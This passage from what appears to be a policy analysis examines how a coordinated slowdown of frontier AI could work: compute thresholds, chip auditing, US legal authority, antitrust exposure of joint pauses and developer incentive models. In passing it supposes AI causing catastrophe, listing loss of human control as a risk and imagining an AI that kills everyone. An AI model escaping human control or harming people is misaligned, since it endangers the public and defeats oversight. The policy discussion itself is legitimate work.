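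A regulator that can keep products off the market needs limits. Under the post's proposal, it could not judge a model's political views and would have to meet the deadlines, and its staff would have to sell relevant investments. Competitors could also examine one another's models and report dangerous behaviour. They would have a strong motive to find faults but also to exaggerate them, so the regulator would have to repeat their tests.

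### Two compute thresholds

A law could set two fixed thresholds for the size of a training run instead of raising the limit every year. Inspectors would supervise runs between the two, and the law would prohibit runs above the higher one. With thresholds of 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, for example, a developer could repeat the Grok 4 run of about 5×10^26 FLOP only if inspectors tested the model during training, and could not start a run of 2×10^27 FLOP.

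The case for the lower threshold is stronger. Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is currently the best measure for identifying which general-purpose models deserve closer examination. Tests can then show whether a particular model is dangerous. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic proposed a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for mandatory independent testing. Experts who responded to the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that scrutiny, extra safeguards, pauses and release need different thresholds based on different measures. They also thought that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

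A prohibition has to use the size of a training run as a proxy for its danger, and that proxy becomes less reliable as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model as capable as Grok 4 would need about 1.7×10^26 FLOP a year later at the slow rate and only 8×10^24 at the fast rate, which is below even Anthropic's proposed threshold for testing.

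If the prohibition threshold is ten times the supervision threshold, developers could reach a capability just above the prohibited level without any supervision after a little over two years at the slow rate, or less than seven months at the fast rate. The prohibition threshold would have to fall regularly to keep the same capabilities out of reach. Belfield explains that governments intended the supervision threshold to rise, so that it would continue to apply to only a few systems. The two thresholds would therefore converge until almost every run large enough to require supervision was also illegal.

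*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) recommends that an expert panel revise the limit regularly. Whenever a model achieved a given result with less computation than earlier models, the panel could lower the limit to match. The paper cites the European Commission, which can update the thresholds in the EU's AI Act without full parliamentary approval. But a panel can react to a new method only after someone reveals or discovers it. Barnett thinks governments would also have to restrict some AI research to hold back progress for more than a few months.

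Computation after training also weakens the thresholds. Many models give better answers when they can reason for longer, so a model from a permitted run might acquire a prohibited capability when its owner uses more computation on each task. This is harder to monitor than training, because a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett notes that the most dangerous uses may still need large clusters that inspectors already monitor, but that depends on how efficient the models become.

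Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* outline a broader measure that counts all the computation behind a model's output, both in training and in use. This would stop a developer from staying under a limit by moving work from one stage to the other. But a regulator would have to decide whether a run may start before anyone could know the full total.

### Checking how companies use their chips

Most of these rules require someone to know what a company's chips are doing. AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors would be enough to check this within the United States. If penalties were harsh, staff interviews and whistleblower protection might even be enough to verify the shares of computing power.

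Technical checks could support the auditors. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to answer in time may be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor does not learn what the chips are computing. Devices that monitor a data centre's network could provide more detail, but they might expose customers' private data.

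Limits built into the chips would go further. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare them to an employer withholding tax before paying wages, and an audit to a later check of the tax return. Some of the necessary hardware is not ready. The AI Futures Project considers this hardware more important for agreements between countries than for rules on domestic companies, because a government can tamper with equipment more easily than a company that officials can inspect.

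Auditors also need a legal right to enter and stay. METR's access at Anthropic was voluntary, so the company could have narrowed it if the findings had threatened a training run. A binding rule would need to work more like bank supervision, in which the bank cannot send the examiners away. Belfield adds that companies that refuse oversight could be penalized by losing the right to accumulate the many advanced chips that frontier training requires.

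### Whether the American government has the authority

AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to slow down, with little preparation. But it says that Congress may need to approve some of its proposals, as well as an agency that can compel audits. Without that approval, the government would have to rely on laws written for other purposes.

One candidate is the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct scarce materials and production capacity towards national defence. Presidents have mainly used it to increase production, so a company could argue that it does not permit an order to train fewer models. Another is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers economic measures against foreign threats. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court ruled that this law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs.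 The ruling did not concern AI, but it suggests that the court would examine a new use of emergency powers closely.

LawAI, a research institute, raises a similar concern in a commentary on a frontier AI bill that Obernolte and Trahan negotiated. It calls the powers that officials have used over frontier AI so far "potentially legally questionable", because they were not written with such systems in mind and the affected company receives no due process. LawAI wants Congress to replace them with legislation as soon as possible.

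The dispute is partly about speed. A president can issue an order within days, but a court may suspend it. An agency following the normal procedure has to publish a draft and consider public comments, which often takes more than a year, and companies can still sue. Members of AI Futures Project give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of coding, the point at which they are confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile. If the earlier dates are right, a law that Congress started drafting only after coding was fully automated would probably come too late.

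The group therefore recommends starting trials now, especially of a published safety share of 5–20%. Companies and the government could also agree in advance which auditors would have access and to what. The trials would show whether the measurements worked before anyone had to rely on them, though they would not settle the legal question.

### How long the United States could slow down alone

AI Futures Project estimates that American developers are about four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. But it thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using methods Americans discovered. If four to eight months of progress took a year, Chinese developers would be moving at one third to two thirds of their present speed.

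A slowdown short of a full stop could last longer, since the American frontier would still be moving, but it would give Chinese developers newer American models to learn from. The group concludes that the United States can gain at most about a year by acting alone, but that an agreement with China could provide years or even decades. These are the judgements of people who favour a slowdown, and no country has tested them by stopping.

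The group also points out that an American lead may be worth less than it appears. American companies cannot reliably protect their models from theft by a foreign government, so China could steal a dangerous model soon after an American company trained it. If companies used a slowdown to improve their security, the United States might have a larger lead at the most dangerous stage than if it had continued at full speed.

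The United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The American limit would therefore depend on estimates of Chinese capabilities, and companies that wanted to escape the limit would have a reason to exaggerate those capabilities. The government would need its own measurements of Chinese models. Barnett recommends such measurements for a different reason, to detect when a rival is approaching a dangerous level.

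Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about when to use the available time. Some would impose aggressive limits immediately, while others see little or no benefit in doing so before AI can automate coding. Starting early gives regulators practice and avoids the risk that they never act, but it may use up part of the lead before the models are dangerous enough to justify it.

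## Whether competing AI companies may lawfully agree to slow down

In the coordination tier, competing developers agree to common limits on their own work, and American antitrust law can treat such an agreement as illegal even if they made it for safety. A developer may generally decide on its own to delay a training run, and a developer that waits because the law requires it is not conspiring with anyone. Airlines at Level 3 airports avoid this antitrust problem because the law requires them to hold slots.

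*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) points out that commitments, notifications, checks and penalties make a joint pause more likely to hold, but also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists. The facilitation tier carries less legal risk because each developer can refuse what the neutral party proposes. But if every developer accepts because it expects the others to, a court may still infer an agreement.

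### Per se illegality and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that a court condemns them without examining their purpose or effects. Holland & Knight lists price fixing, dividing up markets, rigging bids and restricting output in this category. If two cement makers agree to halve their production, they cannot defend the agreement by arguing that it reduced air pollution.

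For most other agreements, courts use the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition in a particular market. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a better product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit.

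A safety defence is hard to make under this test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association forbade engineers to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and the association could not ask a court to make an exception for engineering. AI developers who argue that competition makes them careless would be making a similar argument.

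Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that follows a failed test, because an AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the developers. Courts also hesitate to apply the per se rule to kinds of agreement they have rarely seen. A company's lawyers could not rely on either argument until a court had accepted it.

### Test results, a safety standard and a training cap

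Suppose developer A discovers that its new model can break into protected networks. It tells developers B and C what happened and how to repeat the test, and each decides alone what to do. A court would probably judge this exchange under the rule of reason and allow it, because it helps all three make safer products and leaves their decisions independent. Members of the Frontier Model Forum have an information-sharing agreement of this kind.

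The risk comes from what else A reveals. Safety staff don't need to know a competitor's prices, and they rarely need its release dates. If A mentions that it will postpone its next model by two months, and B and C announce similar delays the following week, a plaintiff could argue that the warning was also an invitation to delay their releases.

The three developers might go further and adopt a common safety standard. Competitors in many industries write standards together, and courts usually apply the rule of reason to them. A standard that requires each developer to run the same hacking test before release still lets each company decide its own timing. But if the standard forbids all three to release anything until every model has passed, it is an agreement to delay jointly. A shared version of Amodei's capability thresholds would fall between the two.

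Companies can also use a standard to exclude a rival. In the 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire safety association with supporters, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of a widely used electrical code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the antitrust laws applied to this campaign. A testing requirement that only the five largest AI developers could afford would invite a similar complaint from smaller developers.

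A joint cap on training carries the most legal risk of the three agreements. If A, B and C agree that none of them will start a run above 10^27 FLOP next year, they are limiting development together, and a court could treat the cap as a plain restriction of output. The developers could reply that training is an input, not a product, and that they still compete on methods, prices and service. But the cap is meant to delay improvements, and customers would get better models later than they would without it.

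If the court applied the per se rule, the developers would almost certainly lose. Under the rule of reason, they would need a benefit to weigh against the delay, most obviously a lower risk of catastrophe. The *Professional Engineers* decision may prevent a court from counting that benefit, because it comes from competing less. Holland & Knight therefore contrasts agreeing to slow down with agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

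### What the cooperative research statute covers

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection from antitrust law. It dates from 1984 and now also covers joint production and standards development. The act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the two federal antitrust agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), within 90 days also limit the damages they may have to pay.

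Private plaintiffs who win an antitrust case normally receive three times their loss. Suppose ten million subscribers pay $20 a month for an AI service, and a court finds that an illegal agreement made it worth 5% less for a year. Each subscriber lost $12, so the total loss is $120 million and the companies owe $360 million. If the agreement was part of a research venture they had reported to the antitrust authorities, they would owe only the $120 million, plus interest and legal costs.

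Holland & Knight calls this protection partial. The law does not cover an agreement that restricts a participant's other research, unless the restriction is necessary to protect confidential information or the venture's results. It also excludes most agreements about what participants may sell. A, B and C could therefore set up a joint laboratory to study why models learn to break into networks, but the law would not cover a promise not to train larger models in their own data centres, even in the same contract.

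The provisions on standards have a similar gap. They protect an organisation that develops voluntary standards through open and balanced procedures, but not the companies that take part. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI might qualify for this protection if it admitted other interested groups on fair terms, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages if they used its meetings to agree on a slowdown.

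### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for pacing, four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They claim that the four companies agreed to coordinate a slowdown, mostly on 12 September, and that this reduces the value of their subscriptions (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

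The plaintiffs object to competitors agreeing to slow down together, which the complaint calls a shortcut that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability" (quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal To Slow AI* (2026)).

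*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the case rests on public statements by the companies' leaders. Amodei had written that the government should mediate talks between developers "or at least enable" them, by issuing a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law before it began. The plaintiffs can present Amodei's statement as an admission that coordination was legally risky, and Altman's as a decision to go ahead anyway.

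Altman's reply can be read more innocently. He wanted to begin giving the public confidence in AI safety, and he specifically promised that day to accept embedded evaluators, which OpenAI can do without its competitors. Musk and Hassabis also expressed agreement, but endorsing an essay is not a promise to its author. To survive an early motion to dismiss, an antitrust complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough.

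The complaint also cites the July letter from employees of frontier companies as evidence that discussions began earlier. The letter is weak proof of an agreement because its signatories could not commit their employers. But they wrote that competitive pressure was too intense for a company to slow down alone, and courts regard it as a sign of collusion when a company does something that would hurt it unless its rivals did the same. If several developers then slow down at once, a plaintiff can use this prisoner's dilemma as evidence that they had a deal.

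Subscribers would also have to show that the agreement harmed them. Anthropic and OpenAI have delayed some work, but each gave its own reasons and chose its own dates. A customer who received a weaker model because Anthropic feared theft has no antitrust claim, since Anthropic could lawfully have made that decision alone.

The court is still dealing with preliminary disputes. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company from the case (Mathur-Ashton 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision keeps the four defendants together but does not determine whether they agreed to anything unlawful.

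### Guidance, separate contracts and supervised talks

The antitrust agencies could explain in advance which kinds of cooperation they accept. They have opened a public inquiry into new guidelines for collaboration between competitors, and Felstead reports that several submissions asked the agencies to protect AI safety work. He wants the guidelines to describe when a court should judge a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it per se.

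A company with a specific plan can describe it in writing to the Justice Department and request a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter about the O'Hare meetings gave airlines similar assurance. But neither guidelines nor a letter can stop customers from suing, and state attorneys general do not have to follow federal enforcement policy. A letter approving a joint slowdown would also have to come from an administration that has dismissed calls to slow down.

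Developers could instead sign separate contracts with a third party, such as the mutual auditor in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. Felstead considers this easier to defend than a direct agreement, but not safe, because one developer's failed test would still stop another developer's work. Courts can treat separate contracts as one agreement if each company signs knowing that its competitors are doing the same. For example, a federal appeals court found in 2015 that Apple had used its individual contracts with book publishers to organise an agreement on e-book prices.

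The contracts would avoid most of the legal risk if each developer promised to pause only when its own model failed. But the contracts would then no longer coordinate the developers, because the failure of one developer's model would not oblige the others to pause.

Government-supervised talks would still let companies coordinate. But AI developers have no equivalent of the law that permits the FAA's meetings with airlines, and an official's presence alone would not protect them from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court said that tacit approval by officials gave the companies no immunity.

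Companies might be able to coordinate a slowdown under section 708 of the Defense Production Act. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies when national defence is under threat, and gives companies that follow the procedure a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. To use it to delay training, the president would have to find that the delay helps national defence. Critics would dispute that finding because of competition with China.

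Congress could avoid the problem by requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution, since a company that obeys a legal duty is not conspiring with its competitors. He also considers it the least likely in the near term.

### The exemption proposed for the defence bill

A narrower statute would leave the slowdown voluntary and only remove the antitrust obstacle. In June 2026, Latta (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed such an exemption in the House of Representatives. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced almost the same text in July as an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill. The version in the Congressional Record (2026) would protect two activities:

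- Companies could exchange information or assistance about serious AI security risks, such as help with weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, loss of human control, or theft by a hostile state.
- They could also coordinate ways of reducing those risks by delaying or limiting the development, training, testing, release or use of AI, provided that they first notified the attorney general in writing.

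The second activity goes well beyond the safety conversations Amodei had in mind and would probably cover the joint training cap. The companies would have to describe the risk and the proposed restriction, but would not need approval. Latta's version would also require them to notify the FTC.

The amendment would require the companies to prove in court that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, though an insubstantial part of the exchange could serve other aims. The attorney general could ask a court to stop them. A company that received information would need internal controls to prevent its staff from using it for any other purpose.

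Because the companies carry the burden of proof, the exemption would give them a defence in court but would not prevent lawsuits like *Buist*. The same delay can also serve both safety and profit. If company A is ahead of B and C, a six-month limit on training reduces the risk and also protects A's lead. A lawyer could not easily assure A that a judge would find the protection of its lead insubstantial.

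The text also has gaps. It expressly rules out price fixing and dividing up markets when companies exchange information, but not when they coordinate delays. The attorney general would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller competitors might never learn what the companies had agreed to limit. The FAA, by contrast, had to publish transcripts of its meetings with airlines.

The amendment's progress is only partly clear. On 13 July the Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", meaning that senators had submitted it but not yet voted on it. In September, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year. The headline describes only an attempt, which suggests that the exemption was later removed. Congress was still negotiating the defence bill at the end of November,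 so supporters may have had another chance to restore it.

### Whether developers need an exemption

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty discourages cooperation even where a court would eventually allow it. A company's chief lawyer has to consider years of litigation, triple damages and further lawsuits by customers and states, so the safest advice is to avoid meeting with competitors. He still opposes a general exemption for AI companies and wants conditions that would prevent them from using safety as a cover for ordinary collusion.

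The evidence that antitrust risk deters developers from coordinating is limited. Members of the Frontier Model Forum share warnings about dangerous capabilities despite the legal uncertainty, and Altman wrote that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption. Developers also have strong commercial reasons not to slow down, and they can cite antitrust law as a respectable excuse. The better evidence for deterrence is that developers have cooperated on information and standards, where the legal risk is low, but have not announced a common limit on training, where it is high, although commercial self-interest would produce the same pattern.

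Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish genuine safety cooperation from a cartel, but that guidance or prompt business review letters would help. One expert said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had shown that their incentives don't lead them to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance. Only one expert clearly accepted the case for an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

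This majority view works better for test results and safety standards than for a joint cap on training. Another contributor attributed the difficulty to *Professional Engineers*, after which agencies and courts may not be allowed to weigh gains in safety against a loss of competition. That expert still preferred guidance because agencies can change it more easily than Congress can amend a law. But if courts cannot count safety as a benefit, agencies can only use guidance to assure developers that they will not take action against them. Developers who want a common cap would then need an exemption or a law that imposes the cap.

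Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks until the federal government takes the lead. Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' main lawyer in *Buist*, accepts that AI could kill everyone, but considers private agreements between profit-seeking companies part of the danger. Their suspicion has some basis in economics, since cartels also hold output below the competitive level. A joint slowdown could let developers spend less on chips while customers kept paying the same subscription prices.

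Outside supervision is the best answer to that suspicion, but the Schiff and Banks amendment provides little of it. A stricter exemption could require the attorney general's approval and publication of the limits, let smaller developers object, and expire after a year unless the government renewed it. Each condition would make a cartel harder to hide but also slow the response to a dangerous model. An exemption might therefore let companies begin a short emergency pause immediately but require approval for anything longer.

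### European Union law

An American exemption would not shield developers that sell in Europe from EU competition law. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly mentions those that limit or control "production, markets, technical development, or investment". A joint cap on training fits that description at least as well as it fits the American concept of an output restriction.

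EU law has a counterpart to per se illegality for agreements whose object is to restrict competition. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a plan by Irish beef processors to reduce excess capacity was such an agreement, even though the industry was in difficulty. The European Commission took a similar approach to technical development in 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

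The treaty does allow restrictive agreements that improve products or promote technical or economic progress. The companies must show that consumers receive a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable, and that enough competition remains. A shared safety test could meet these conditions. A joint cap would be harder to justify, because the companies would have to argue that slower technical development is a form of progress. As in the United States, developers would be safer if a law left them no choice about slowing down.

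## Whether the incentives carry over to AI developers

Even if antitrust law let competing developers set a common limit, each would still need a reason to keep to it. Airlines at a Level 2 airport have several reasons to cooperate, since they suffer from the delays they cause, they deal with the same facilitator every season, and their refusals may lead to Level 3. No published proposal seems to apply the three airport levels to training runs. Whether the levels would work there depends on how far AI developers have similar reasons to cooperate.

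### How a threat can produce voluntary restraint

Economists have studied background threats mainly in environmental policy. In *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), a regulator offers a polluting firm an agreement, and the legislature may pass a law if the firm refuses. If the law would cost the firm $10 million and has a 30% chance of passing, the firm's expected loss from refusing is $3 million. It should therefore accept any agreement that costs less than that and removes the threat.

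*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), a related working paper by the same two economists, found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. A higher chance of legislation generally leads the firm to cut more pollution under the agreement. With several firms, free riding can make an agreement less likely.

Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, work through an example with two identical firms. Each emits 10 units of pollution and earns $100. The cost of cutting emissions, in dollars, is the square of the number of units cut, so cutting two units costs a firm $4 and cutting four costs $16. The regulator wants total emissions of 16 units and threatens to tax both firms $4 a unit if they miss the target.

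| What the firms do | First firm earns | Second firm earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both cut two units | $96 | $96 |
| Only the first cuts, by four units | $84 | $100 |
| Neither acts, and both pay the tax | $64 | $64 |

If the second firm does nothing, the first still prefers to cut four units, because it then earns $84 rather than $64. The second firm therefore has no reason to help, so in the model one firm free-rides and the industry still meets the target. With a target of 12 units, a firm acting alone would earn only $36, the same as under the tax needed to meet that target. It would then gain nothing by acting alone, and the agreement may fail.

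Dawson and Segerson find a similar pattern in larger industries, in which some firms take part, the others free-ride, and the industry keeps more profit than it would under the tax. But in their model the threat is certain and every firm knows what the tax will be, whereas American AI developers don't know whether Congress will limit training or how it would do so.

The model also has a target for total emissions, so one firm can make up for another by cutting more. An airline at a crowded airport can likewise make up for another by giving up more of its own flights. Developers could do this under a limit on the industry's total computing power. But if the aim is to keep every AI model below a dangerous level of capability, one free rider among five developers could defeat it even if the other four stopped completely, because cancelling their own runs would not make the fifth developer's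 model any safer.

### One developer's choice

A simple rule shows what a single developer has to weigh. It slows down if:

Δp·m + b ≥ c

Here Δp is how much the developer's choice lowers the chance of a binding tier, m is what that tier would cost the developer, b is the direct benefit of slowing down, such as fewer accidents or better security, and c is the cost of slowing down. The rule leaves out a lot, including uncertainty about all four numbers.

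Suppose m is 10, b is 0.5 and c is 3, in any unit of money. If the developer's restraint lowers the chance of a law by 40 percentage points, slowing down is worth 4.5, which is more than c, so it complies. If restraint lowers the chance by only 5 points, slowing down is worth 1, which is less than c, so it refuses. The developer breaks even at 25 points.

The number of developers matters because each one's influence tends to shrink as the group grows. Suppose each developer loses 3 by slowing down, and restraint by the whole industry would lower the chance of a law by 60 percentage points, with every developer contributing equally. With two developers, each accounts for 30 points and values its own restraint at 3.5, so it complies. With five, each accounts for 12 points and values its own restraint at 1.7, so it refuses. Yet all five would be better off if everyone slowed down, since each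 would gain 6.5 and lose only 3.

A precise trigger can change this. If a single refusal is enough to bring in the law, a developer that expects the other four to cooperate controls all 60 points and will cooperate too. But such a trigger is fragile, because one company that doesn't mind the law can cause it to be imposed on everyone. The European gas target depended on total savings, so it could be met even if a few countries fell short, but each country had less influence over the outcome.

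A private penalty for refusing also helps. At Level 2 airports, an airline that refuses to move a flight can lose the historic rights it would otherwise have earned. In the example, a developer whose restraint lowers the chance of a law by only 5 points would comply if it lost another 2 by refusing.

None of this works if a law is unlikely. If developers believed that a binding limit had a 5% chance of passing before 2029, a developer could lower that chance by at most 5 percentage points, so even one whose behaviour decided the matter would be in the same position as the one that refused. Better odds of legislation under a new president would help only if companies already took them into account.

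Companies can also lower the chance of a law by lobbying. If $1 million of lobbying reduced that chance by 25 percentage points, it would be a better investment than a $3 million slowdown with the same effect. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* treats the chance of legislation as the outcome of a contest between an environmental lobby and a polluters' lobby. In that model, a voluntary agreement that benefits society still emerges, and it is more efficient than a legal quota. However, the regulator in the model bargains for a cut in pollution, while the White House Accord contains no request to cut training.

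The rule also favours whichever step lowers the chance of a law most cheaply, even if it doesn't reduce danger. If hiring an auditor costs a company 0.2 and lowers the chance of a law by 10 percentage points, the company gains 1 and has no need to delay a training run. Companies may therefore prefer visible measures to costly ones.

### A leader that prefers the law

So far m has been positive, meaning that the binding tier would hurt the developer. A leading company may expect to benefit from it, because a law would also restrain the rivals trying to overtake it. If the law is worth 4 to the leader, m is −4, and the prospect of a law gives it a reason not to slow down voluntarily. With Δp at 0.4, slowing down would reduce the leader's expected benefit from a law by 1.6. Even if its direct benefit from slowing down were 4, which would be enough if no law were in prospect, the total would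 be 2.4 and it would refuse.

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, had this kind of motive in mind when he accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture agenda". Fortune (2026) adds a reason to be suspicious of the timing of Anthropic's June call for a coordinated slowdown. The company had confidentially filed for a stock market listing a week earlier. It had also recently overtaken OpenAI as the most valuable AI developer, at $965 billion, so it had a large position to protect.

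But a company that sincerely expects a law to prevent a catastrophe would also have a negative m. Either motive would lead a company to support legislation publicly, so that support is poor evidence of either. A better test is whether the company accepts rules that would take away its lead, such as requiring the biggest users of computing power to make larger cuts, as California did with its heaviest water users.

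A developer that wants a law can still have a reason to slow down first. If its delay shows politicians that a slowdown is practical, a law becomes more likely. If the chance rises by 10 percentage points, Δp is −0.1, and multiplying it by −4 adds 0.4 to the value of restraint. This could help explain why Anthropic delayed a training run while campaigning for legislation, although the company gave security and safety as its reasons for the delay.

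A leader with a negative m is most dangerous to a tiered scheme when it can trigger the binding tier itself. Airlines can request Level 3 but cannot impose it, and a scheme for AI developers would need a similar rule that lets them request the binding tier but leaves the decision to someone else.

### How much of the harm a developer bears

Airlines have some reason to avoid overcrowding an airport even without a regulator. *Airport Congestion When Carriers Have Market Power* (Brueckner, 2002) shows that an airline takes into account the congestion it imposes on its own flights, but not on other airlines' flights. An airline with 60% of an airport's flights bears about 60% of the delay it causes.

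Suppose one more flight at 8 a.m. causes delays that cost all airlines and passengers $10,000. The airline with 60% of the flights bears $6,000 of this, so it adds the flight only if it expects to earn more than that. An airline with 10% of the flights bears $1,000 and adds the flight if it expects to earn $1,001. From society's point of view, neither should add it unless it is worth at least $10,000. Part of the airline's cost comes from its passengers, who pay less for a flight they expect to be late.

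A toll can correct the difference. In a second paper from the same year, *Internalization of Airport Congestion*, Brueckner extends the result to airlines with hubs at different airports and derives the same formula:

toll = damage from an extra flight × (1 − the airline's share of flights)

Under such a toll, Delta, with about 70% of the flights in Atlanta, would pay 30% of the damage, while AirTran, with around 10%, would pay 90%. Brueckner admits in Access Magazine that small airlines would fiercely oppose it.

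The evidence that airlines behave this way is mixed. Brueckner found that among the 25 most congested American airports, delays were fewer where a few airlines had most of the flights, after allowing for other causes. But the economist Joseph Daniel argues that when a large airline cuts its flights, small ones fill the gap. The large airline's delays then don't fall, so it has no reason to keep holding back. American and United made a similar complaint at O'Hare in 2004.

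The formula works because the airlines that cause delays also suffer from them. AI developers are in a different position. If a criminal uses a model to shut down hospitals, most of the victims may never have bought anything from its developer. A company with 40% of the market would bear less than 40% of the harm, possibly much less.

The share of the harm that a developer bears also tends to fall as the harm grows. A developer that causes $100 million of damage can pay for all of it if a court holds it liable. A developer worth $1 trillion that causes $20 trillion of damage can lose at most its $1 trillion, or 5% of the total. On the largest risks, it would have less reason for restraint than an airline with 10% of an airport's flights.

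An AI that killed everyone would kill the developer's managers too, so a chief executive who takes that possibility seriously has a strong personal reason to be careful, whatever the company's market share. But the benefit of one company slowing down depends on how much of the danger comes from that company. If the executive expects a rival to build the same model three months later, stopping would delay the danger by only three months, and the company may lose its business.

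Even a monopoly would not remove the problem in AI development. Brueckner finds that an airline with an airport to itself takes all the congestion into account, so it needs no toll. An AI developer without competitors would have no one to race, but it would still keep the profits from a risky model while others bore most of the harm from a disaster.

### Building up a baseline

If a regulator divides a limit according to past use, developers have a reason to use more before it takes effect. Suppose three developers use 100, 60 and 40 units of computing power for research, and the regulator caps the total at 200. At first, the cap changes nothing. But if the third developer adds 40 units before the regulator measures past use, the total is 240 and everyone has to cut back by a sixth:

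| Developer | Share if nobody expands | Use after the third adds 40 | New share of the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 83 |
| Second | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Third | 40 | 80 | 67 |

The third developer gains 27 units, all from its rivals, which can defend themselves by expanding too. If all three double their use of computing power, they end up with 100, 60 and 40 units again but have paid for twice as much computing power. If only the first two double theirs, the third's share falls to 22 units, so each developer has to expand because it expects the others to.

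Restraint would reduce a developer's share for the same reason. If the third developer had voluntarily cut its use from 40 units to 20 before the measurement, it would also have received 22, and the other two would have shared the rest.

Airlines at O'Hare faced a similar temptation, but an airline loses money on flights with too few passengers. A developer can use extra chips to serve customers until it needs them. It may not have to buy any, because it can move existing chips from customer service to research during the months that count.

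The FAA dealt with the problem by using a season that had already ended as its baseline. An AI regulator could do the same, but a past baseline would quickly become outdated in such a fast-growing industry. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI had about 10% of the five leading developers' computing capacity at the end of 2025. A cap based on that date would hold it to 10% even if it had since grown faster than the others.

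Outside estimates are also too uncertain to use for dividing anything among the companies. If Google DeepMind's figure varied across Epoch AI's 90% interval while the others stayed at their medians, its share of the five companies' total would range from 18% to 36%. A regulator would have to use the companies' own records and audit them.

### Airports and AI developers compared

| Condition | Airports | European gas and Californian water | American chemicals | AI developers |
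|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable limit | Flights an hour | Percentage cuts | No numerical target | Computation is measurable, danger is not |
| Visibility of breaches | High, since airlines publish schedules | Regular reports | Public emissions data that are hard to compare | Low without inside access |
| Harm to those who do nothing | Delays to their own flights | High bills or empty reservoirs | Mainly a worse reputation | Some losses of their own, but little of a catastrophe |
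| Repetition | Two seasons a year | Monthly or two-monthly checks | Yearly reports | Frequent new models, though one could be decisive |
| Entry | Needs a slot at Level 3 | Hardly relevant | Firms can stay outside the association | Expensive at the frontier, cheaper a year later |
| Rivals out of reach | Few | Few | Non-members | Developers abroad |
| Next tier | Level 3, backed by law | Mandatory cut or emergency order | None | A law that the president would probably veto |

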